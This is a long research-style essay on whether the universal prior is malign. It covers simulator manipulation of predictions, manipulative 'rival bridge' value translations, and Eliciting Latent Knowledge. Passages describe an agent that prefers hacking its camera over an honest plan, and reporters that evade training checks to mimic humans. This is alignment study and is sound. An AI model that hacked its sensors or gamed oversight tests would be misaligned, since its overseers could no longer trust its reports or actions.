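Suppose that the intended program for some observer takes 1,000 bits, while a simple universe with agents and an output channel takes 300. If the agents spread their effort evenly over N data streams, each stream receives 1/N of their weight, as if their program were log₂ N bits longer. They outweigh the intended program only if N is less than 2⁷⁰⁰. As the objection says, they can't do this for every observer with a 1,000-bit description, because there could be nearly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such observers. But the agents have no interest in most of them. The article argues that universes containing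 an AI with great influence over the future are unusual, and so attract far more of the agents' attention than a typical complicated universe. Christiano thinks log₂ N is rather small once N counts only the predictions the agents want to influence.

Cohen pointed out that the agents can't gain an advantage by targeting fewer streams. If each group of agents serves only 1% of the important streams, it gives each of those a hundred times more weight. But if the groups choose different streams, only 1% of the groups serve any particular stream, so the two effects cancel.

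The article also suggests that the agents might watch for data arriving at some simple place in their universe. Another commenter proposes that they could use the data to work out which universe it came from, instead of choosing a target in advance. This would not avoid the penalty, because the agents would be unsure what came next until they had identified the universe, and their program would lose weight each time the data surprised them.

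Charlie Steiner started from the same doubt about pigeons in a 2022 post that LessWrong lists among the variations on Christiano's argument. Steiner roughly estimated the lengths of both kinds of program and concluded, with about 85% confidence, that the prior is malign. Steiner's main reservation was that someone might find a clever way to write the laws of physics around an observer, which would shorten the intended program.

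### Wei Dai's comparison

Wei Dai compares the two programs term by term in a comment quoted in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*. Dai assumes that Adversaria, the simulators' universe, has the same laws of physics P as Predictoria, the universe where someone uses the prior. Only their starting conditions differ. Adversaria's inhabitants have colonised their universe and run a trillion simulations of Predictoria at once. Each is a full-scale physical reconstruction with hidden nanobots that can interfere with crucial events. The lengths are:

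- **Real planet:** K(P) + K(Predictoria's starting conditions | P) + K(pointer to the planet)
- **Simulated planet:** K(P) + K(Adversaria's starting conditions | P) + K(pointer to the simulation)

The terms for the laws of physics cancel. The simulation technology and the nanobots add nothing to the description length, because they develop from Adversaria's starting conditions without further instructions. If the remaining terms are about equal, each simulation has about the same weight as the real planet, so a trillion simulations together outweigh it by a factor of a trillion, or about 40 bits.

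Dai also requires that civilisations like Adversaria's are not much rarer than civilisations like Predictoria's. They can be somewhat rarer without erasing the simulators' lead. If one civilisation in a million goes on to run such simulations, the lead falls by 20 bits, to about 20.

In Dai's argument, the simulators gain their advantage by making many copies, and they would keep it even if bridge rules had no length. Every reconstruction contains a physical camera, and a program that reads it needs the same long rule for turning fields into pixels as a program that reads the real camera.

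It depends on the pointers being equally long. In a reply to a commenter, Wyeth denies that running a trillion simulations gives a trillion times the weight of running one, because a single simulation could be put somewhere with an unusually short description, but most of a trillion could not. Wyeth's point that the simulator hypothesis weakens over time was a reply to Dai. Dai argues that the simulators can abandon each simulation soon after interfering and start a new one from an untouched copy, so their combined weight never falls.

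Wyeth reduces the problem to whether Adversaria's laws take more bits to specify than a pointer to the predictor in Predictoria. Adversaria would also need to point to the same planet, which is why Wyeth at first rejected the argument, but its inhabitants care only about decision-makers, so most of that pointer takes no extra bits.

Wyeth then finds a limit to this advantage. Intelligent life spreads throughout Adversaria, so describing intelligence takes few bits beyond those that describe Adversaria's laws. The intended program could use the same description to find the predictor in Predictoria. Its pointer therefore can't be much longer than the description of Adversaria's laws, and the agents can't gain much from this part of the comparison.

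### Cohen's estimates

Cohen had made a similar point in his 2021 exchange with Christiano. If it helps to concentrate on data streams that matter for decisions, a program could do so without relying on agents. It would search possible universes for these streams and output them in proportion to their weight in the universal prior. This program makes the anthropic update, but no one inside it controls the output, so it never deviates.

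*Summary of the Acausal Attack Issue for AIXI* considers a related program containing an agent whose only goal is to predict accurately. It argues that specifying such an agent probably takes more bits than specifying physical laws that eventually produce manipulative agents. That argument doesn't apply to Cohen's program, which doesn't need such an agent.

Cohen estimated how many bits each requirement adds. An estimate of 18 bits means that about one case in 262,000 meets the requirement. The ranges are his 50% intervals for the figure he would settle on after thinking for an hour.

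| Requirement | Estimate (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The output has not yet begun | 18 | 10–30 |
| The agents guess well about a channel they can control | 40, later 25 | 18–150, later 15–60 |
| They decide to output the reweighted prior | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to deviate | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Total for the agents** | **96, later 81** | |
| **Direct program for the reweighting** | **30** | 18–100 |

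The "reweighted prior" is the universal prior restricted to streams that matter for important decisions. Cohen's first estimates make the agents' route 66 bits longer than the direct program, so the odds favour the direct program by about 7 × 10¹⁹ to 1. He lowered the third estimate to 25 bits after Christiano suggested a different way of specifying the channel, which reduces the gap to 51 bits and the odds to about 2 × 10¹⁵ to 1.

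The table omits the bits needed to describe a particular camera on Earth. Both routes have to single out this camera from all the important data streams, and Cohen argued that this takes the same number of bits either way, so they cancel.

Kosoy's illustration and Cohen's estimates can both be right, because they compare the agents with different programs. The agents could lead a program that spells out physics and a bridge rule by 100 bits and still trail the direct program by 66 bits. In that case, most of the weight would go to a program that finds the important data streams and predicts them honestly.

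### Guessing the output rule

The third requirement is the largest item in Cohen's sum and has the widest range. It reflects his argument that the agents can't see how their universe produces output. For the machine he described, with 3⁸⁰ equally likely output rules, the agents' uncertainty is 80 · log₂ 3, or about 127 bits. Let q(r) be the probability that they act as if rule r were the true one. Then

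E[ log₂ q(true rule) ] ≤ −127,

where E averages over the possible rules. The general limit is minus the entropy of the rule, which measures in bits how uncertain it is. Cohen's later estimate of 40 bits is much more generous to the agents.

Christiano accepted the inequality but denied that it settled the matter, because the agents can serve many channels at once and rules that read a given camera are rarer than rules that read something the agents control. Each doubling of the number of rules they serve saves them one bit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that among all machines with enough extra states to read a camera, a fraction 2⁻²⁰⁰ read a given camera and a fraction 2⁻¹⁵⁰ read something the agents control. The agents then have a 50-bit advantage, even though they almost always guess wrong.

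Cohen also argued from symmetry that the agents can't know which way they are pushing a prediction, because for every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally likely machine writes a 0. Christiano replied that a machine that inverts the agents' signal inverts the whole message, including the part that has to match the user's past data, and the mismatch eliminates it. Only machines that decode the signal correctly keep any weight, and these all make the prediction the agents want. The symmetry penalizes the agents' hypothesis and the intended hypothesis equally, by one bit each.

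Cohen later conceded that agents who write a long string somewhere in their world make that string more likely to appear in the output, because the output should have a short description given the world. He still thought this gave them only slight and imprecise control.

### Which line decides the dispute?

Removing the third requirement would cut the agents' total to 56 bits, still 26 more than the direct program's.

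Christiano proposed replacing the first three requirements with a single search, in which a program scans many universes for a pattern that agents can engineer as a signal, then outputs what the signal encodes. This works much like Cohen's direct program but looks for something else. Christiano thought it extremely likely that some signal would be easier to specify than "a data stream that someone uses for predictions worth manipulating". For example, the program might look for the most common sequence or the highest-energy experiments.

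Cohen granted that such a search would save the agents a significant number of bits. But he noted that the search would have to find signals that agents had actually sent, choose between competing signals, and decide how to read a physical pattern as bits. He tentatively guessed that the two searches differ by no more than 8 to 15 bits. Christiano also suggested that if agents produce the pattern mainly to be found, the search largely covers their decision to send a message, the fourth item in Cohen's table.

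The table below combines these suggestions. It uses the end of Cohen's guessed range that most favours the agents, where the search for signals is 15 bits shorter than the direct program.

| Assumption | Agents (bits) | Direct program (bits) | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's first estimates | 96 | 30 | 7 × 10¹⁹ to 1 for the direct program |
| Channel lowered to 25 bits | 81 | 30 | 2 × 10¹⁵ to 1 for the direct program |
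| Channel costs nothing | 56 | 30 | 7 × 10⁷ to 1 for the direct program |
| Search for signals replaces the first three items | 35 | 30 | 32 to 1 for the direct program |
| The same, and the decision to send costs nothing | 20 | 30 | 1,024 to 1 for the agents |

The length of the direct program matters most. At 100 bits, the upper end of Cohen's range, the agents would be ahead by 4 bits on his first total and 19 bits on his second, even without Christiano's changes. The dispute therefore depends on whether a short rule can pick out important predictions, and whether that rule is shorter than the best rule for picking out signals. No one has written either rule. Dai's scenario also complicates the direct program, because a search for important decision-makers would find the ones in the reconstructions too. Their data streams end in interference, and excluding them would make the rule longer.

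The two items about the agents' decisions add up to 20 bits, so about one civilisation in a million both sends the streams and deviates. Christiano found this surprisingly low, though not indefensible. Cohen explained the 5 bits for deviating by supposing that 31 out of 32 civilisations that try to influence their output do so to survive, and never deviate because they believe a wrong bit would end their simulation.

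Motives matter less if the agents are far ahead on everything else. A predictor's beliefs depend on the ratio of the hypotheses' weights, and a large ratio can fall a long way before the beliefs change much. In Christiano's example, agents with 1,000 times the weight of the intended hypothesis have 99.9% of the total. If they halve their chance of acting, they still have 99.8%. Cohen had compared such gambles to buying a $100 pair of shoes with a probability of 1%, which cuts the cost and the benefit equally. The comparison is fair when the two sides have similar weights, but a civilisation with a 20-bit lead could act one time in a thousand and still have about 1,000 times its rival's weight.

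### What remains without the bridge?

Kosoy thinks the agents would lose their astronomical advantage if hypotheses didn't need bridge rules. Hypotheses would then only have to explain the laws of physics, and she asks what the simulator hypothesis explains about those laws that the true hypothesis does not. Christiano agrees that this would remove one of the agents' advantages, but he expects the problem to remain because they would still benefit from concentrating on important decisions.

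Part of this disagreement is about classification. Kosoy treats the explanation of why the AI occupies such an important position as something that shortens the bridge rule, while Christiano lists it separately.

Christiano also includes in the agents' advantage their freedom to target users whose reference machine happens to favour the agents' physics. Kosoy is more optimistic, arguing that agents who evolve in universes favoured by some bias tend to share that bias and to target universes that fit it. The true hypothesis for such a universe benefits from the same bias, so the agents gain little advantage over it. Her argument doesn't cover Dai's simulators, whose universe has the same laws as the one they copy and who rely on the number of copies they make.

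## Does the argument carry over to translating values between two world models?

The argument carries over, under conditions that designers can partly control. Simulated agents who can write predictions to an output channel can also write translations there, and nobody checks most translations afterwards. But a program that relies on such agents needs an input channel, which a predictor doesn't need. The program must also be shorter than every program that gives the intended translation, including those whose simulated agents translate honestly.

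### A person defined by the shortest program

The nearest precedent predates the argument about cameras. In *Hazards for formal specifications*, Christiano (2011) considered attempts to define a person mathematically using description length. One could record someone's answers to some questions, find the shortest program that gives the same answers, and use that program to answer new questions.

Christiano saw several ways this could fail. If our universe has a short description, the shortest program will consist mostly of that description and reveal nothing about the person in particular. Someone with far greater resources may be simulating the person and could predict what the recording session will produce. A simulator who can alter the person's surroundings controls the results without the person noticing. The person may also realise that others are trying to learn their behaviour, and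 shape their answers accordingly. Christiano thought a different measure of complexity or a more specific model of computation might solve some of these problems but would not easily solve them all.

Four months later, *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano 2012) precisely defined a goal for an AI, using a definition that still relied on the simplest model consistent with a person's recorded behaviour. ("Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a procedure for working out its goal instead of the goal itself.) Christiano did not consider this goal an adequate way to control an AI, but it was the first precise one he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible results.

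*Computation Hazards*, an early summary of ideas from Christiano and others, adds that an agent simulated inside a question-answering system might use earlier questions to work out what the questioners' universe is like and how they think. The agent might also distort the system's output to get people to free it.

A translation map, like a program that stands in for a person, has to fit a limited record, and people then rely on it for cases outside that record.

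### A bridge with agents inside it

No published work appears to apply the argument to translation maps, so the construction and arithmetic below are new. The works cited support only the steps attributed to them.

Suppose an agent looks for the shortest program that turns states of its new world model W′ into states of its old model W and agrees with the calibration data. The intended map, c, is one candidate. A *rival bridge* is a program that works as follows:

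1. It runs a universe with simple laws until agents control much of it.
2. It writes the state to be translated at some place in that universe, along with descriptions of W and W′.
3. It keeps running the universe while the inhabitants study the message and decide on an answer.
4. It reads their answer from an output channel and returns it as the translation.

If W′ is a detailed model of our universe, it includes the programmers and their records, so the inhabitants can use the message to look up which states the programmers labelled and how. They repeat those labels when asked about the calibration data, and answer as they please about everything else. If the agent is the diamond maximiser, they could answer "a universe full of diamond" whenever the new state contains a lot of something they value. The agent would then give such states the highest score and try to bring them about.

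nostalgebraist's *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that simulated agents can neither compute the universal prior nor simulate anyone who uses it. This objection is weaker for translation between world models, because the inhabitants of a rival bridge receive a model of the questioners' world along with the question, so they don't have to search other universes for someone to influence. They still have to guess that an agent might adopt their answers. Whether any real agent has enough computing power to run such a program is a separate question.

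The defence of the universal prior that Wyeth recalls in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* also fails here. In that defence, the prior is a guide to which universe one lives in. But what the programmers meant by "diamond" is a fact about the programmers, and a short program for an alien civilisation's answer is no evidence that the programmers meant that answer.

### The break-even condition

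The rival bridge is shorter than the intended map if

u + i + o + d < K(c | W, W′).

The terms on the left are all in bits:

- **u** specifies a universe in which agents arise.
- **i** specifies the input channel, which is where, when and in what format the program writes the question.
- **o** specifies the output channel.
- **d** singles out a universe whose inhabitants answer the calibration questions correctly and then choose to interfere.

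The term d measures how rare universes with interfering inhabitants are, since the program itself contains no instruction to interfere. If one universe in 2ᵈ has such inhabitants, picking out one of these universes takes about d more bits than picking out any universe with agents. For an agent that weights all candidate maps, the same rarity divides the rivals' combined weight by 2ᵈ. As in any two-part code, the total length on both sides also includes the bits needed to correct any wrong calibration answers.

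The range of 10 to 1,000 bytes in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives 80 to 8,000 bits for u. This already includes a simple output channel, so adding o slightly overstates the rival's length. The other figures are illustrative. The 25 bits for o and 20 bits for d are borrowed from Cohen's estimates for agents who influence predictions, and the 40 bits for i are assumed. These three terms total 85 bits. The table compares the rival with programs of three invented lengths that spell out the intended map as explicit rules.

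| Universe (bits) | Rival's total (bits) | Against a 100-bit map | Against a 1,000-bit map | Against a 10,000-bit map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 165 | Map shorter by 65 | Rival shorter by 835 | Rival shorter by 9,835 |
| 1,000 | 1,085 | Map shorter by 985 | Map shorter by 85 | Rival shorter by 8,915 |
| 8,000 | 8,085 | Map shorter by 7,985 | Map shorter by 7,085 | Rival shorter by 1,915 |

Either the intended bridge or the malign one can be shorter, depending mostly on how complicated the agent's values are. A hundred bits might be enough to specify "carbon is a nucleus with six protons" if W′ already contains protons. Rules that find people among quantum fields and measure their wellbeing could take thousands of bits, so goals of that kind are the most vulnerable to a malign bridge. The indirect map, which contains no hostile agents, may be shorter than both.

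### Honest translators limit the lead

The largest leads in the table are leads over a map that spells out its rules, and the intended map may have a shorter program. K(c | W, W′) is the length of the shortest program of any kind that computes c, and this program may contain simulated agents too. Suppose the inhabitants of some universe always give the intended translation. A program can run that universe and read their answers. If it takes h bits to single out such a universe, then

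K(c | W, W′) ≤ u + i + o + h.

The rival can therefore be shorter than the intended map by at most h − d bits. It is shorter only if honest translators are rarer than manipulative ones, however long the explicit rules are.

Cohen's guess that 31 out of 32 civilisations never deviate would put honest translators about 5 bits ahead. But in his account, they stay honest because they fear ending their simulation. A rival bridge stops after reading its answer, right or wrong, so inhabitants who understand their situation have no such reason to be honest. If 31 out of 32 interfered instead, manipulators would be about 5 bits ahead. A civilisation that bothers to answer probably wants something in return, which suggests that manipulators are more common, but some civilisations might simply want to help. Nobody has evidence about the proportions. Honest translators must also be competent enough to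 give the intended answer in situations the programmers never imagined, which increases h.

Mistakes in the calibration data help the manipulators. Suppose the programmers mislabel 10 states out of 1,000. The intended map translates these states correctly, so its score must include a record of the ten exceptions, and just identifying them takes about 78 bits. Manipulative inhabitants can find the mistakes in W′ and repeat them without adding any bits to their own map's score. Ten bad labels could therefore matter far more than whether most civilisations are honest.

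### What an input channel costs

A program that predicts a camera only has to read from its universe, but a rival bridge also has to write a message into its universe. The inhabitants must then notice the message, recognise it as a question and decode it.

One method that takes few bits to specify is to put the question next to the universe's starting pattern. Each question then produces a different history, and agents must arise and answer correctly in every one. If this happens independently with probability p for each of N calibration questions, only a fraction pᴺ of universes pass, which adds N · log₂(1/p) bits to d. With 1,000 questions, that is 14.5 bits if p is 99%, 152 bits if p is 90%, and 1,000 bits if p is 50%. A large set of calibration data can therefore defeat this kind of rival even though its inhabitants could work out every answer. Honest translators would need the same extra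 bits, so the added length favors the program that spells out its rules.

The program can avoid this repeated gamble by running the universe once, up to some late step, and inserting each question into a separate copy of the universe at that step. Each question then reaches the same civilisation. The program must specify the step and a place where someone will look, but some very late steps have short descriptions.

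The program could also do without the input channel and print the whole map at once, as a list of translations in the order W′ lists its states. This might take an enormous amount of time, but running time doesn't count towards description length. However, the inhabitants would no longer receive the two world models and would have to guess which ones mattered. If they spread their effort over a billion pairs of models, each pair gets a billionth of their weight, as if the program were about 30 bits longer. In that case, the need for an input puts the rivals at a disadvantage of at most about 30 bits, because they can always print a list instead.

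### Both sides can use the world models

Using conditional description length shortens the description of the intended map, because the map can refer to protons without defining them. The two models also describe the same world and predict similar observations, so a program can rule out many maps by requiring translations to preserve those predictions. It then needs fewer bits to pick out the intended map.

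However, the rival can use the same models. If W′ describes a universe as rich as ours, the rival doesn't need to specify a universe of its own. It can run W′ and put its questions to a civilisation somewhere in it. Suppose the instruction to do this takes 10 bits, instead of the 80 to 8,000 needed for a new universe. With the earlier figures for the other terms, the rival takes 95 bits, which is shorter than even the 100-bit map. This doesn't work with a model like the five-square corridor, because nothing lives in it.

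A 5-bit lead could easily reverse on another reference machine. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* describes a convergence between machines, but that convergence needs a continuing supply of data. Two agents with the same models and labels but different reference machines could therefore disagree forever about whether to trust the rival.

### A one-bit lead

If an agent acts only on the shortest map, a rival map that is one bit shorter than the intended map fully determines the agent's choices. Suppose plan A fills space with diamond and plan B fills it with what the rival's inhabitants want. The intended map scores A at 1 and B at 0, and the rival map does the opposite, so an agent that uses only the rival map chooses B.

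An agent that weights the two maps by length gives the rival map a weight of 2/3 and the intended map 1/3. It scores plan B at 2/3 and plan A at 1/3, so it also chooses B. But if a compromise, plan C, scores 0.7 under both maps, the weighted agent prefers C. The agent that uses only the shortest map still chooses B.

A disadvantage of weighting the maps is that a longer rival still has some influence. A rival ten bits longer than the shortest map has no effect on an agent that uses only the shortest map. With weighting, that rival has about a thousandth of the weight and can change a plan's score by up to a thousandth of the utility function's range.

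Prediction theory shows a similar contrast. Poland and Hutter study a "static" predictor, which predicts each step using only the hypothesis with the best total score. They bound its total squared error by 21 divided by the true hypothesis's weight. For a 10-bit hypothesis, the bound is 21,504, compared with 6.9 for the mixture. Both bounds assume that the predictor sees the true symbol after every step, but an agent that translates its values doesn't get this kind of correction.

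### Why the error bound gives no protection

*Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* proves a simple version of Solomonoff's bound for data without noise. A predictor that always chooses the symbol with the most weight behind it makes at most log₂(1/w) mistakes, where w is the weight of the true hypothesis. For a 1,000-bit hypothesis, that is at most 1,000 mistakes. When the predictor is wrong, the hypotheses that predicted the true symbol hold at most half of the remaining weight. All the others are ruled out, so each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight. The bound follows because the true hypothesis is never ruled out, so the remaining weight never falls below w.

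The same work extends its bounds to labelling, in which a predictor receives an item, guesses its label and then sees the true label. Translating states is a task of this kind, so the bounds would apply if someone supplied the right translation after every guess. The work also covers late feedback. A delay of 100 steps is expected to make the bound about 100 times larger, and there is no bound if feedback never arrives.

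Calibration data provide only a finite number of right answers. After those run out, a rival bridge can mistranslate every state the agent encounters without losing any weight, so its inhabitants can interfere as often as they like. Simulated agents who influence predictions, by contrast, lose their weight when they deviate, so they have to save their deviation for an important decision.

More calibration data would expose the inhabitants only if it included a state they would mistranslate. If they mistranslate one state in a million, a thousand labelled states chosen at random would have about a 0.1% chance of including one. In practice the programmers can't choose at random, because they can label only situations they understand, and the inhabitants can tell which situations those are.

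*Implications of automated ontology identification* asks whether an algorithm could find human concepts in an unfamiliar model after seeing only a narrow set of labelled cases. A commenter imagines two settings with identical labelled cases but different right answers to some further question. A method given only those cases can't be right in both settings, so a safe method must not answer yes. A defender of the post replies that this argument would prove statistical learning impossible. Labelled photographs of cats and dogs are also compatible with some question that isn't quite about cats and dogs, yet classifiers learn to tell cats from dogs.

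Classifiers succeed when new photographs resemble the labelled ones and nobody has chosen where the errors fall. With a rival bridge, someone has chosen them. The agent may also use its abilities to create situations unlike any that the programmers labelled.

Another example from the same discussion shows that the labels may settle little even without an adversary. A surgical robot could replace a dog's body with its mirror image. Every organ would be healthy, but the dog would starve because its reversed molecules could not use any food on Earth. Someone who had never heard of molecular handedness might label thousands of healthy and sick dogs without ruling this out. Rotating the dog would be harmless, and so would reflecting a diamond. An algorithm would need information about what people value in dogs to identify which of these simple changes matters.

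### Choosing the model and the bridge together

An agent can choose its world model W′ and its bridge together, or choose W′ first. Choosing both together adds K(W′) to the score of a bridge rule. A model with a bridge rule attached is a program that outputs observations, so the original argument about predictions applies unchanged. If the agent fixes W′ first, the intended side of the comparison no longer includes K(W′).

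Suppose, with invented numbers, that the intended physics takes 1,000 bits to specify and its bridge rule 3,000, while a universe with agents and an output channel takes 3,500. If the agent chooses the physics and bridge rule together, it picks the simulators' universe, whose description is 500 bits shorter. If it fixes the physics first, the simulators' universe has to be specified inside the bridge rule, which makes that rule 500 bits longer than the intended one. Fixing the physics first no longer helps if the simulators can reuse the laws in W′. In Wei Dai's scenario, for example, both universes have the same laws, so the bits needed to specify them cancel even in a joint choice.

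Choosing the translation map together with the world model gives the rival another advantage. A single universe of simulators can both predict the agent's observations and translate its values, so its description counts only once toward the rival's length. Beyond that, the rival needs only the two channels and inhabitants willing to use both.

Choosing the world model and the translation map together can distort the agent's physics even with no simulators involved. Arbital's diamond maximiser believed in an enormous computer made of classical atoms because it could not consider anything better. An agent that can consider quantum physics might reach the same belief by minimising the total length of the model and the map. Suppose the classical computer takes 500 bits more to describe than quantum physics, but lets the agent keep its old concept of carbon and so avoid a 600-bit translation map.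 The total is then 100 bits shorter with the classical computer. Both models predict the webcam equally well, so no observation would correct the mistake.

De Blanc's method avoids this because it takes both models as fixed. In practice, de Blanc expects an agent to assign probabilities to many models, and suggests translating the utility function into all of them before anyone switches the agent on. The difficulty of translating into a model then doesn't affect the probability the agent assigns to that model.

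### When the fixed model already contains simulators

Fixing the model first helps only if the model is sound. If the agent selected W′ by description length, W′ may describe a universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. According to W′, the programmers' labelled carbon samples were simulated, so any map that fits the calibration data must translate simulated carbon as carbon. Even a faithful map then leaves the agent open to manipulation. For instance, W′ might predict that the simulators will fill the simulation with diamond if the agent does what they want.

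*Probable environment hacking* describes a similar danger for any goal that refers to the causes of an AI's sense data. Suppose an AI is meant to do what its programmers want, and identifies them as the people who cause the keystrokes it receives. A distant superintelligence could simulate so many copies of the AI that a simulation becomes the most probable cause of the keystrokes. The superintelligence could then choose what the AI believes about its programmers. The direct cause of the harm is the AI's own reasoning about the superintelligence, which would prefer not to run any simulations as long as the AI expects them.

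*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) uses the term "anthropic capture" for a predictor's belief that its data come from a simulation. If the predictor's initial probability for this is high enough, the belief could persist whatever its users ask it to assume. A predictor that is very uncertain about how its cameras work is also vulnerable, because it may take seriously the hypothesis that its data come from simulated cameras. A well-understood bridge rule from W′ to the camera should therefore give some protection before the agent starts translating its values.

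A compromised model also shortens the rival bridge. W′ already contains simulators who know about the programmers and want to influence the agent, so the rival bridge doesn't have to specify another universe and needs few extra bits to specify inhabitants willing to interfere.

### Conditions for inheriting the weakness

A rival bridge beats the intended map only if the first three conditions below hold. The remaining conditions affect the size of its lead or the harm it can do.

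| Condition | Favours the rival | Favours the intended map |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that count as maps | Any program, including one that runs a universe | Only kinds of map that have no room for agents |
| Intended map spelled out as rules | Longer than u + i + o + d | Shorter than u + i + o + d |
| Honest translators | Rarer than manipulators (h > d), or penalised for labelling mistakes that manipulators repeat | At least as common as manipulators, with accurate labels |
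| Calibration questions | Few, or all put to one civilisation | Many, each requiring agents to arise afresh, with the intended map spelled out as rules |
| New world model | Rich enough to contain civilisations | Too small to contain agents |
| Order of choice | Model and bridge together, or a fixed model that contains simulators | Bridge chosen after a model free of simulators |
| Feedback | Ends with the calibration data | Someone supplies the right translation soon after each use |
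| Use of the maps when the rival leads slightly | The agent acts on the shortest map alone | The agent weights the maps and can find a compromise |

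## Can the shortest bridge be wrong when no agent is trying to corrupt it?

The indirect map, which returns what a human would conclude from the predicted observations, can mistranslate even without hostile agents, and it may be the shortest map. It translates correctly whenever the observations are a good guide to the world, and nearly all calibration data come from such cases.

### Christiano's two maps

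Christiano described the problem formally in 2021. A human has a world model W = (S, P, Ω, O), where S is the set of possible histories, P gives their probabilities, Ω is the set of possible observations, such as videos, and O gives the observation that each history would produce. The AI has its own model, W′ = (S′, P′, Ω, O′). The histories in S′ may divide up the world differently from those in S, but they produce the same kinds of observation.

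The intended map c takes each history in S′ to the history in S that describes the same events. For example, it might group particles into objects and sort plants into the kinds that people recognise. The indirect map c* is

c*(s′) = P( s | O(s) = O′(s′) ).

It works out what s′ would look like, then returns what the human should believe after seeing that. It ignores everything else in s′.

Suppose the observation is a video of a room. Before seeing it, the human thinks there is a 50% chance that the room contains a cat, a 49.9% chance that it is empty and the camera works, and a 0.1% chance that it is empty and someone has hacked the camera to show a cat. If the video shows a cat, the human should be 99.8% sure that the cat is real. The indirect map uses only the video, even if the AI's model describes a hack in full detail.

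| What W′ describes | Video | Intended map | Indirect map |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real cat | Cat | Real cat | Real cat (99.8%) |
| A hacked camera | Cat | Hacked camera | Real cat (99.8%) |

An agent that scores its plans with the indirect map has a reason to hack the camera. Suppose its goal is to have a cat in the room, and its best honest plan works 95% of the time. The indirect map gives a score of 0.948 to this plan and 0.998 to a hack that always works. The intended map would give the honest plan 0.95 and the hack 0.

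The intended map also loses information. If the human has never heard of bacteria, the map can convey only that Alice is sick. Christiano at first thought this was a severe problem, but later thought it was probably manageable, because events people can't describe matter to them only through consequences they can describe.

### Which map is shorter?

Measuring a map's length given both models strongly favours the indirect map. The models already contain O, O′ and P, so the indirect map's program only has to apply O′ to a history and condition P on the result. Its length is therefore a small constant, however complicated the models are. The intended map may have to specify which patterns of particles count as cats, which could take thousands of bits.

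Labels for ordinary cases hardly reduce this lead. The indirect map gives a real cat a probability of 99.8%, so recording the correct label takes about 0.003 bits, or 3 bits for a thousand labels. The label for a successful hack takes about 9 bits, because the indirect map gives it a probability of 0.2%. If the indirect map's program took 30 bits and the intended map's took 1,000 (both figures are invented), the programmers would need 109 labelled hacks, all invisible on the video, before the intended map had the lower score.

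Christiano compared the lengths differently, because he assumed that the AI would have to learn the human's model too. On his account, the intended map requires describing c, while the indirect map requires describing W, which takes less description than it otherwise would because W and W′ describe the same world. He thought W would probably take fewer bits than c. People learn their world models roughly by searching for simple ones that predict well, so W should be short for its accuracy. He saw no similar reason for c to be short.

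He was not confident in this argument, and considered several ways it could fail:

- W′ and c together nearly determine W, so the bits spent on c might save as many bits on W.
- The intended map might be short once it has to respect the structure that the two models share. He found this less plausible.
- If a program had to specify the map before it had O, O′ or P, the intended map might be much shorter than the indirect one.

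The first possibility doesn't help when W is given, because the agent already has the model that the map would help determine.

De Blanc's search for maps that let each model simulate the other somewhat supports the second. The search is a short program that takes the two models as input, so its result has a short description however many states the models have. It also compares how states respond to actions, so it could distinguish a real cat from a hacked camera if walking into the room has different results in each case. Nobody has found a similar rule that produces the intended map for a realistic model, but if one exists, the indirect map might be only tens of bits shorter, and a few labelled hacks would be enough to reverse that.

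### The human simulator and the direct translator

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) apply the same idea to machine learning. They imagine an AI that operates a vault to protect a diamond. A *predictor* takes a video and a sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A *reporter* reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. A reporter that uses the intended map is a *direct translator*, and one that uses the indirect map is a *human simulator*. Both fit the training labels perfectly if people label every case correctly, but the human simulator fits better if people make mistakes, because it makes the same ones.

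One proposal in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is to penalise complicated reporters. This could favour a direct translator, which only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor, over a human simulator, which has to contain a human world model and a method of inference. The paper's counterexample is a very large predictor. The direct translator may grow with the predictor, while the human simulator's length depends only on the human's model. For example, finding the people in a room takes a longer rule if the predictor describes molecules instead of solid objects, and a still longer one if it describes atoms or fields.

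Suppose a human simulator takes a million bits, and a direct translator takes 300,000 for a predictor that describes solid objects, plus 300,000 for each further level. The direct translator is then shorter for solid objects, molecules and atoms, but longer for fields, at 1.2 million bits. Christiano and colleagues concede that their example is not very realistic, and that the progression can't continue indefinitely because the physical world has finite complexity. But they say existing neural networks already seem complicated enough to make translation complex.

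These figures include the length of the human's model. An agent that already has this model as W doesn't need to describe it again, so the human simulator can be shorter even when the predictor is simple.

Another proposal is to penalise reporters that work with many different predictors. A human simulator does, because it reads only the predicted video, whereas a direct translator depends on the details of one predictor. But a human simulator can avoid the penalty by checking for the predictor it expects and giving nonsensical answers if it finds another. This check adds few bits if the predictor has a short description, and almost none when description length is conditional on W′, because W′ specifies the predictor.

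Better labels also have limits. A human operator could stage break-ins and label them correctly, since the operator knows what happened. Suppose a person could think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software. The operator uses number 9, while an observer who considers only numbers 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer mislabels the break-in, but one that checks all hundred flaws labels it correctly. The second reporter is still a human simulator and will miss an attack based on physics that no human knows. The 109 labelled hacks in the cat example might therefore only replace one human simulator with a more careful one.

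### The 2022 prize results

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published the report, offered prizes for solutions. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. The center's *ELK prize results* do not separately assess penalising complexity. Most of the counterexamples there start from cases where human simulation is much simpler and faster than direct translation, and show that another kind of training test would not correct this.

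Some proposals rewarded reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state, which differs between a real cat and a hacked camera even when the video is the same. But a human simulator can pass this test by using the state as a random seed. In the cat example, it would match the human's probabilities by answering "hacked" for about one cat video in 500, whether or not someone had really hacked the camera. This extra step is simple, so a human simulator that was much shorter than the honest reporter would still be shorter after adding it.

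Other proposals compressed the predictor's state, keeping only what the reporter needs to answer a chosen set of questions. The most compact code could use the human simulator's probabilities for the answers. Such a code would discard everything that has no meaning in the human's model and reproduce the human simulator's errors. The Alignment Research Center was unsure whether anyone could compute it in practice, but that difficulty wouldn't rule it out if designers choose by description length, which ignores computing time.

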